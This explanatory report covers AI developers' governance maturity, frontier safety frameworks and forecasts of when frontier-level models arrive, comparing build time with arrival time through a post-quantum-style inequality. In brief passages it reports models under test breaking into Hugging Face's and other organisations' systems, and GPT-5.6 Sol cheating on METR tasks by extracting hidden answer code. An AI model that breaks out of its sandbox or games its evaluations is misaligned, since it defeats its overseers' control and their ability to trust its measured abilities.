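# How long organisations need to build AI governance, and how soon frontier-level models arrive

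## What governance maturity and frontier-level models are

In a company that develops AI models, governance means the people, procedures and powers that determine how the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, how it protects the model from theft, and whether it releases the model. Companies build this governance while they build the models, and nothing ensures that they finish the governance first.

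Suppose a mid-sized developer expects to finish its next model in nine months. Its current model is well behind the best, and the company has so far managed with a page of principles on its website and one researcher who runs safety tests when asked. The next model may be good enough at hacking to cross a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The company would then need specialists to design and interpret the tests, computers secure enough to prevent theft of the model, a way to monitor users, and someone with the authority to stop the release. It has none of these today, and it is unclear whether it could have them working in nine months.

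METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies developers' safety policies, has a template for firms in roughly this position, called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The developer starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and adopts fuller measures once its models pass a threshold of general capability. A firm with one researcher could adopt the template in an afternoon, but doing so would not give it more staff.

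### The five levels of maturity

Governance maturity is the degree to which an organisation's risk procedures are defined, staffed, followed in practice, checked and improved. The idea comes from software engineering. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a method for the US government to judge the firms that wrote its software. This work led to the Capability Maturity Model, from which most later maturity scales derive. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out the model's five levels. It covers software projects, but each level has a counterpart in the testing and release of AI models.

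At level 1, "Initial", staff improvise. Good work depends on particular people and is lost when they leave, and in a crisis project teams drop their planned procedures. For example, an AI company might have one researcher who runs tests when asked. If the launch moves to an earlier date while she is on holiday, the company releases the model untested. The developer with nine months to go is at this level.

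At level 2, "Repeatable", managers plan and track each project, and a team can repeat what worked on earlier, similar projects. Procedures may still differ between teams. An AI company at this level schedules safety tests before every release and keeps the results, but the teams behind its coding model and its chatbot may test for hacking ability in different ways.

Level 3, "Defined", requires one documented process for the whole organisation, which each project adapts. It also requires a permanent group to maintain the process and a training programme to teach it. Every AI model release goes through the same review, and the same written conditions can block any release. An auditor could look up who approved any past model and on what evidence.

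An organisation at level 4, "Managed", sets numerical goals and measures its process well enough to tell a real change from noise. An AI developer at this level would know what share of attacks its safeguards stop and how much that share varies between tests, and it would have set the minimum share they must stop before it releases a model. At level 5, "Optimizing", the organisation traces failures to their causes, changes the process to prevent them, and checks that the change helped.

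Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give a small example of the measurement that the upper levels require. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. The goal had a baseline, a deadline and a result, but Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and meeting one such goal does not bring a whole organisation to level 4.

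The scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks organisations but does not measure the distance between them. A firm at level 4 is therefore not twice as mature as one at level 2, and the steps between levels need not take equal time. Paulk and his co-authors guessed that the first step takes several years and each of the others about two. A firm reaches a level only when it meets all the goals set for that level, so excellent testing is not enough if nobody tracks whether the tests took place.

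Paulk and colleagues thought that a firm in a hurry could not go straight to level 3. A level 1 firm can benefit from borrowing a higher-level practice, such as peer review. But without management discipline underneath, the firm sets the practice aside under schedule and cost pressure, and processes of this kind "fail at the very point they are needed most". At higher levels, a firm that starts measuring before it has a common process collects figures that mean something different in every project. If the argument carries over to AI, the developer with nine months can hire expert testers quickly, but their review will hold only if the manager responsible for the launch cannot waive it. The argument is strongest for the lower levels, because in 1993 so few software organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 that the model's designers partly defined those levels by analogy with other industries.

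Newer scales for AI have the same structure. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes one for companies that use AI agents, with five levels across twelve domains of governance. It also objects that such scales in general measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities. That objection seems correct, because a developer could put every release through the same well-measured review and still be testing for the wrong danger. The scales also give little help with moving up a level. McClure and Gerdau (2026), in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, cite a review of 15 AI maturity models in which only six included advice on how to move from one stage to the next. Organisations can also slip back, as xAI did when it fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future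 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### What a frontier safety framework contains

AI developers write down most of their governance in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply when those capabilities appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and identified nine elements.

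| Element | What the developer undertakes to do | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protect the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Keep users from misusing a released model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
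| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold back a model if the safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop developing a model on the same grounds | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | Say when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Arrange internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
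| Updates | Revise the policy from time to time | 12 |

The dangers that appear most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Thresholds usually come in tiers. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

All twelve companies promise oversight and revision. A third of them do not say when they would stop development, probably the promise on the list that would cost the most to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes other differences between frameworks, such as how much safety margin they leave between a test result and the threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or delete the model. The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new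 versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, all later than the comparison in the table.

METR's (2025) example framework has a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers, where a developer would record when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. It also has sections on qualified testing teams and readiness for serious incidents. A company has to recruit the testing teams and rehearse its incident response well before the date it has estimated.

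### Published, followed, and working under pressure

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It makes sense to list these duties separately, because publishing a safety policy doesn't ensure that staff follow it, or that it will still work when following it becomes expensive or the model does something nobody planned for. People often say a company "has" a safety policy when they know only that it has published one.

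Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists some firms that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but had yet to publish one. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company follows its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve frameworks and judged many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. By its scoring, a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would reach 54%, three times the current median. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) sorts developers by how far they have implemented their frameworks, but its top category is based on the companies' own survey answers.

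The software institute ran into the same difficulty. Too many people took its maturity questionnaire for the model itself, and its assessors used the answers only to prepare for a visit, in which they interviewed staff and read internal documents. They looked for five signs that a process was really in place:

- senior management has committed itself to the process;
- the people who run it have the money, structure and training they need;
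- they carry out the activities;
- somebody measures how the process is going;
- somebody verifies that the work follows the procedure.

A published framework is evidence of the first sign and says little about the other four.

A safeguard already in place can fail against a sufficiently capable model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model in a closed computing environment) alone. It now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%. By August, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework.

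The record of late 2026 is better on resisting commercial pressure. OpenAI paused some internal training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, is transferring more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects. Both accounts come from the companies, but delaying a model hurts a developer commercially, so the delays are fairly good evidence that someone inside each company can halt work. The developer with nine months, by contrast, has no safety projects to transfer people to.

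### Three meanings of arrival

A frontier-level model can mean one about as capable as the best in existence, or one that crosses a stated threshold of danger. These definitions can cover different models because the best models keep improving while the threshold stays fixed. A model months behind the leaders can still be dangerous. "Arrival" is even less precise, and the window, the time left to build governance before the model arrives, depends on which model's arrival is meant.

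The arrival of a frontier-level model may mean that the best model in the world crosses a threshold, as when OpenAI's Astra neared the company's critical level for cyberattack in August 2026. The developer of such a model has to be ready before anyone has experience with a similar one. It also has to be ready early in the model's life. OpenAI divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Any safeguards that a threshold requires during development are due in the research stage, well before any launch. The leading developer has some control over the date because it can delay its own training, but perhaps not by much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks a substantial delay when only a few months separate the leading American companies.

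Arrival can also mean that a follower's own model reaches a level the leaders have already passed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes for AI testing jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One task simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 browser vulnerabilities, the leaders gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

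A follower therefore gets extra months, during which it can read the leaders' frameworks and test results. The British institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and Amodei put Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind. But it is hard to date the point at which a model gains an ability. Kimi K3, for example, succeeded in attacking a small network once in ten tries. A developer that ran only five attempts on a model with that success rate would see no successes about 59% of the time, and might conclude that it still had a year. The mistake is worse for a company that publishes its weights because, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out, nobody can take an open model back. Moonshot has since reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before it publishes the weights as planned, according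 to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

A frontier-level model arrives at a hospital, bank or ministry when it becomes available to that organisation, on a date other people choose. GPT-6.1 Astra existed inside OpenAI for some time without being available elsewhere. When a developer sells access through its own servers, it keeps its safeguards running and can withdraw the service. Once it publishes the weights, any organisation with enough computing power can have the model the same day, and so can anyone who wants to attack that organisation. Some organisations have had no choice about a model's arrival and no notice of it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents of 2026 in which models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, three organisations in Anthropic's case, and three companies in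 Google's.

Regulators don't build models, but unlike ordinary users, they may need to be ready before a model launches. A regulator that only supervises products on the market has until the launch to prepare. If the law lets it block training or internal use, as Amodei has proposed, it must be able to judge a model as early as the developer does, so it has roughly as much time as the leading developer. This requires skill in testing and verification, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks among the weaker parts of governance readiness.

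One organisation can face several of these dates at once. The developer whose own model is nine months away may have engineers who want to download somebody else's open model next week. If that model can already do what the developer fears from its own, the developer needs the secure computers and the monitoring by then too.

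## How to compare build time with arrival time

Each of those dates can go into the same calculation. Let S be the number of months until the organisation starts work, B its build time, and A the number of months until the model arrives. The organisation is ready in time if

S + B < A

The latest safe start is therefore A − B, where A is the date the safeguards fall due and B is the time needed to build them. If a model launches in month 20 but needs its safeguards from month 12, A is 12. If the developer with nine months to go needs a year to build its next model's safeguards, it should have started three months ago.

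Nobody knows A or B exactly, so the organisation needs to know the probability that S + B is less than A. Comparing typical values is not enough, because a build that typically takes two years may not fit into a typical window of three and a half if the work overruns or the model comes early.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation thinks its build will take 12 months (probability 0.2), 24 months (0.5) or 48 months (0.3). It expects the model in 9, 30, 54 or 120 months, with the probabilities in the table, and assumes that build time and arrival time are independent. For each arrival date, the table shows the chance that the organisation finishes first, and that chance multiplied by the probability of the date.

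| Arrival, in months | Probability | Chance of finishing first, starting now | Contribution | Chance of finishing first, starting in a year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 54 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 120 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1 | | **0.71** | | **0.50** |

If the organisation starts now, it has a 71% chance of being ready in time. If it waits a year, the chance is 50%.

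Comparing only the medians would have hidden most of this. The median build time is 24 months and the median arrival time is about 42 months (any value from 30 to 54 would qualify), so the organisation appears to have 18 months to spare. If it waits a year before starting, it is as likely to be late as not, even though the medians still leave a margin of six months.

If the organisation could guarantee the 12-month build, its chance of finishing before the model arrives would rise only to 80%, because the model might arrive in nine months. The example also makes the effect of delay look abrupt. A five-month delay does not change the chance, but a six-month delay lowers it by the full 21 percentage points. A forecast spread over every month would show a gradual decline.

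### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have used a similar inequality for planning for more than a decade. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and replacing that encryption takes years. Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo stated the rule at a workshop in September 2013. He let x be the time data must stay secure, y the time to migrate to new encryption, and z the time until someone builds the quantum computer. *The 4th ETSI/IQC Workshop on Quantum Safe Cryptography, Toronto*, CryptoWorks21's account of a later meeting in the same series, quotes his original wording: "if x+y>z, we have a serious problem".

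The x is there because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once the machine exists. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs five years to migrate, and a quantum computer will arrive in 12. Although the hospital finishes migrating seven years before the machine arrives, the records it sent just before finishing must stay secret until year 15, and an adversary who stored them can read them in year 12. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore advised that systems needing long-term confidentiality migrate even sooner than others.

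If x is dropped and work starts today, Mosca's rule is the readiness inequality reversed, so it shows when an organisation will be late. AI governance has no close counterpart to x, since weak governance of today's models does most of its harm today. The two cases also differ in who controls the dates. A company can shorten its own migration, as *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) points out, but has no say over when the quantum computer arrives. A leading AI developer has some control over both its own build time and when frontier-level models arrive.

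At the Toronto meeting in 2016, Brian LaMacchia, then Microsoft's head of security and cryptography, publicly worked out his latest safe start. The people building quantum computers at Microsoft had told him to expect one in 15 years, so he assumed 2030, counted backwards, and found he was "out of time". Others at the meeting put the chance of a quantum computer at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. A planner who used only the median date would have ignored the one-in-seven chance of a quantum computer by 2026.

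Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, criticises Mosca's inequality on these grounds, calling it "a binary rule on a point estimate". He replaces the single arrival date with a probability curve fitted to a survey of 26 experts, who gave a 28–49% chance of a code-breaking machine within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. He then estimates how much an organisation loses by delaying. The arrival date accounted for 3–17% of the uncertainty in the loss from quantum attack, while the value of the data and how fast new data accumulated accounted for 73–91%. The percentages are illustrative, because Shaw's inputs were assumptions based on public documents about four systems, but they suggest that an organisation can learn more by listing what it has to protect than by refining its forecast. The arrival date probably matters more for AI, where some plausible dates are only months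 away.

*GAUGE* (2026) proposes that an organisation should migrate once the probability that a quantum computer able to break its encryption will arrive passes a threshold, which depends on the cost of migrating and how long the data must stay secret. When the dates are certain, this rule reduces to Mosca's inequality. It is better than the rule in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), which argues that migrating today is rational if there is any chance at all of such a computer arriving while the data must stay secret. That rule is too strong because it ignores the cost of migrating and would justify spending on very remote dangers.

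*GAUGE* also calculates the risk a deadline implies. The US standards body NIST has proposed to disallow the old encryption after 2035. Allowing three more years for migration, *GAUGE* finds that an organisation working to this deadline accepts about an 18% chance of exposure for data that must stay secret for five years, and about an 83% chance for data that must stay secret for 30 years. A start date for AI governance implies a risk in the same way. In the worked example, managers who wait a year accept a 50% chance of being late, whether or not they have calculated it.

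### When the requirement keeps rising

The comparison so far assumes that the required standard stays fixed. But a more capable model may need stronger safeguards than the one before, so the standard may rise while the organisation is still building. Suppose the required level of governance rises by one every 12 months, and the organisation takes 24 months to climb one level. These rates are also illustrative, and the levels have no upper limit, unlike those on the five-level scale.

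| Months from now | Required level | Organisation's level | Readiness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 48 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The readiness gap grows by one level every two years even though the organisation meets every milestone in its plan. An early start only postpones the problem, since an organisation that began two levels ahead of the requirement would lose its lead after 48 months. An organisation can stay ready only if it climbs faster or the requirement rises more slowly. A developer has some influence over the requirement because it can decline to train a stronger model, but a bank has much less because its attackers may use anyone's model.

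The standards for quantum-resistant encryption face a similar problem. In late 2026 Anthropic disclosed mathematical results that raise theoretical doubts about structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main new standards. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, an independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but urged organisations to use the highest security levels available and to keep migrating. An organisation that had migrated to a lower level may now have to redo part of its work.

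### Races, and the value of being partly ready

The 71% in the worked example depends on build time and arrival time being independent. In a race between developers, they probably aren't. A company afraid of falling behind brings forward its training runs and moves safety engineers onto the product, so the model arrives sooner and governance takes longer to build.

If a race halved every arrival time in the example, a company that started building now would have a 50% chance of being ready, down from 71%. The chance would also be 50% if the race instead made every build take one and a half times as long. If the race did both, the chance would be 25%, but a company that revised only its arrival forecast would put it at 50%.

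The link between build time and arrival time can also help. Early warning may lead an organisation to build faster. In the example, if the shortest builds always went with the earliest arrivals, the chance would be 80% instead of 71%. Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* reports that Google responded to such warning signs in 2026 by bringing its migration date forward to 2029. It cited progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and new estimates of the resources needed to break current encryption. Moving a target date is easier than meeting it, however. Anthropic's decision to postpone training and transfer staff to safety work had the opposite effect of a race, giving the company both more time and more people for that work.

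The inequality also gives only a yes or a no. It counts an organisation one month from finishing as no more ready than one that never started, even though the first has most of its safeguards working. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which wants faster migration to quantum-resistant encryption, recommends partial measures. It told organisations that updating their servers often reduces risk immediately, without a major redesign. Organisations should isolate and monitor systems that cannot be fixed immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The US government has also staggered its deadlines. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the most important systems must change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, while agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration.

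If partial readiness has value, the order of the work matters. Shaw applies a rule from scheduling theory that divides the loss each job would prevent per month by the months it takes, and puts the job with the highest result first. Suppose an AI developer can restrict access to its model's weights in two months, preventing four units of expected loss a month, and set up a testing team in six months, preventing six units a month. The access controls score 2 and the testing team scores 1. If the developer does the access controls first, its expected loss before both jobs are done is 56 units, compared with 68 in the other order. Either order takes eight months, so both jobs would be done before a nine-month arrival, for which the worked example gave no chance of full readiness.

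The rule is exact only when one team does one job at a time and the monthly losses stay constant. But the expected loss from weak AI safeguards probably rises as the model's arrival approaches. Some jobs also depend on others, which limits how freely a developer can reorder them. For example, testing depends on the authority to stop a release.

### Planning without a single forecast

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that public institutions cannot rely on any single forecast of AI progress, and that their governance should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at roughly its current rate or accelerates. He draws on OECD scenarios that range from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD attaches no probabilities to them and says the evidence is insufficient to rule any of them out. Xavier proposes that institutions monitor what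 models can do, agree in advance which findings will trigger tighter controls, and review their arrangements every three or six months. His proposal synthesises other work, and he has not tested it.

Mark Pecen, who chairs the quantum technologies committee of the European standards body ETSI, takes a similar view of encryption. In Computer Weekly's *Shrinking PQC timeline highlights immediate risk to data security*, he says the real concern is that adversaries are already collecting data, regardless of when a quantum computer arrives. His argument is stronger for encryption than for AI governance, because this collection gives organisations a reason to act now under almost any forecast.

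Forecasts also call for caution because the inequality accounts for the risk of finishing late but not the risk of building the wrong thing. An organisation that acts on an early forecast may spend two years on safeguards for a danger that turns out to be minor, and may then find them hard to abandon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem as one side of an "evidence dilemma"; the other is that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Regular reviews reduce the harm from an early mistake, but they take up staff time.

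The calculation is still useful because a planner can run it for several possible arrival dates without predicting any of them. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a method for planning the migration of large networks, does this for quantum computers arriving in 5, 10 and 15 years, which it calls "planning scenarios rather than predictions". It then checks whether a service's urgency rating changes between scenarios. If the rating stays the same, the planner can act on it without deciding which date is right.

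*Quantum Horizon* (2026) compared start dates and adoption rates for moving Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, to quantum-resistant encryption. Starting in 2026 worked in every scenario it tried, with the migration finishing around 2029 to 2031, years before even an early quantum computer in 2035. The migration failed only when it started around 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early. The networks can therefore decide to start soon without knowing when a quantum computer will arrive.

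No plan in the AI example always works, because one of its models arrives in nine months. But an organisation can still use each row of the table to see how much a delay would reduce its chance of being ready, without knowing the probabilities of arrival. If the model comes in 30 months, starting now gives a 70% chance of being ready and starting in a year gives 20%. If it comes in 54 months, the chances are 100% and 70%. To decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario, the organisation has to judge, at least roughly, how likely each one is.

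People who disagree about the forecast may still agree about the decision. With the build times in the example, an organisation will not be fully ready on either start date if the model arrives within a year, and will have enough time on both if it arrives after more than five years. Someone who expects the model in nine months and someone who expects it in ten years would therefore agree that waiting a year does not affect full readiness. Only forecasts that put arrival between one and five years away could change that answer.

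## How soon frontier-level models are expected

For many organisations, a frontier-level model is less than a year away or already here. Leading developers have already crossed some of their own capability thresholds, and a bank may get a few weeks' notice of a new model. Longer timelines apply to companies that have not yet trained a strong model, and to forecasts of AI far more advanced than today's.

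### How fast the best models are improving

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on most of its hundred-odd tasks. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster. The person in this comparison is new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

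METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the estimate for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, METR put the doubling time at 89 days. The drop to 131 days came mostly from the new tasks rather than new models, so the choice of tasks can shift the doubling time by about a fifth. METR had also timed people on 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the human time for the rest.

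By then the tasks were starting to become too easy for the best models. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its recent estimates by up to 20%. By April it put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it had too few failures to show the limit of its ability. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above that.

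A different problem appeared in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time is second-hand, but it is close to the four months in METR's earlier chart. The models did much worse at work that requires judgment.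 METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect on how long organisations have to prepare. Suppose a company expects to need new safeguards once models can complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), up from a working week (40 hours). That increase takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. A company that needs two years to build the safeguards would be late at the recent rate but have over a year to spare at the old one. The one-year threshold is hypothetical, because nobody has established which time horizon corresponds to which danger.

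Forecasts that extrapolated the old trend have so far been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher in early 2026, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. If reports of a horizon of one working week are right, the best models had reached about twice that by the autumn.

### What the forecasts predict

Time horizons do not show when AI will be able to do a whole job, so forecasters add their own assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the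 group reported slightly shorter timelines again, with somewhat more confidence because it had improved its model and evidence.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the views of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two questions that use other definitions. Its "weakly general" system must pass a set of tests that includes a school maths exam and an old Atari game. Its "general" system must also be able to direct a robot that assembles a model car.

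| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
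| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The dates are 22 years apart partly because the milestones are different. An automated coder has to master one occupation, in which a computer can check much of the work, while the institute's AGI has to master every occupation on the list, so its date depends on whichever proves hardest. Even the two Metaculus dates are four years apart, probably in part because only one of them requires a robot.

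The dates in the last two rows, 2047 and 2050, apply only if most of the panel's members agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Someone who shared both of the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder to speed up AI research, which would bring the other milestones forward. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 could accept an automated coder in 2028, but would then have to believe that automating the remaining occupations would take another two decades, even with the extra programming capacity.

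Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. An organisation that had planned around Kokotajlo's median would have lost more than a year of preparation time in a single quarter.

Frontier safety frameworks use none of these milestones as capability thresholds, so a company could accept the panel's date of 2050 for AGI and still need its strongest safeguards against hacking this year.

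### Thresholds that leading developers have crossed

OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. High means roughly that a model could remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution and had not established that the model had reached that level.

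On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the rating means Astra can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely by itself. This time OpenAI had direct evidence, because during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

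The two designations are 208 days apart, just under seven months. The abilities may have been closer together, since a precautionary label can be applied before any model warrants it. The safeguards were also due before September. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes restrictions that followed tests of Astra that month. The interval to August is six months.

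This interval shows how little time a leading developer can have between two tiers of its own framework, though one interval at one company, for one kind of danger, is not a trend. By comparison, the software maturity scale's designers guess that a typical step up the scale takes about two years.

Anthropic may have crossed a different kind of threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by then. In August 2026 it said that its models had not reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed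 about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly below the threshold, and the bottom of METR's range is well below it. Anthropic also redacted most of its reasoning for the 80%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought the company had probably crossed the threshold. Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Cotra is right, the time for putting those safeguards in place ran out sooner than most forecasters expected.

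METR's evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. A developer or regulator that uses public launches to estimate when such models arrive will therefore date their arrival too late.

### Followers, newcomers and users

A company behind the leaders can use its lag to estimate how long it has before its models reach the current frontier. The British institute puts the lag at four to seven months, and Amodei puts it at six to 12. If these estimates also hold for Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, followers will reach its level between January and September 2027. The hardest skills, such as the browser attacks at which Kimi K3 failed, may take longer.

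A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four to seven months behind has a horizon between a quarter and a half as long as the leading model's. It will still cross the same threshold, but later.

A new company has more time to build governance before it has a frontier-level model, but it has to build everything else at the same time. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok 4 28 months later, in July 2025. Grok 4 performed about as well as the best models of the time, and METR added it to its chart within weeks. Few founders can raise money and buy chips as fast as Musk did, so most newcomers that train their own models would need longer. But a newcomer that starts from someone else's open-weight model can have a strong system on its first day, which leaves no time to build governance beforehand.

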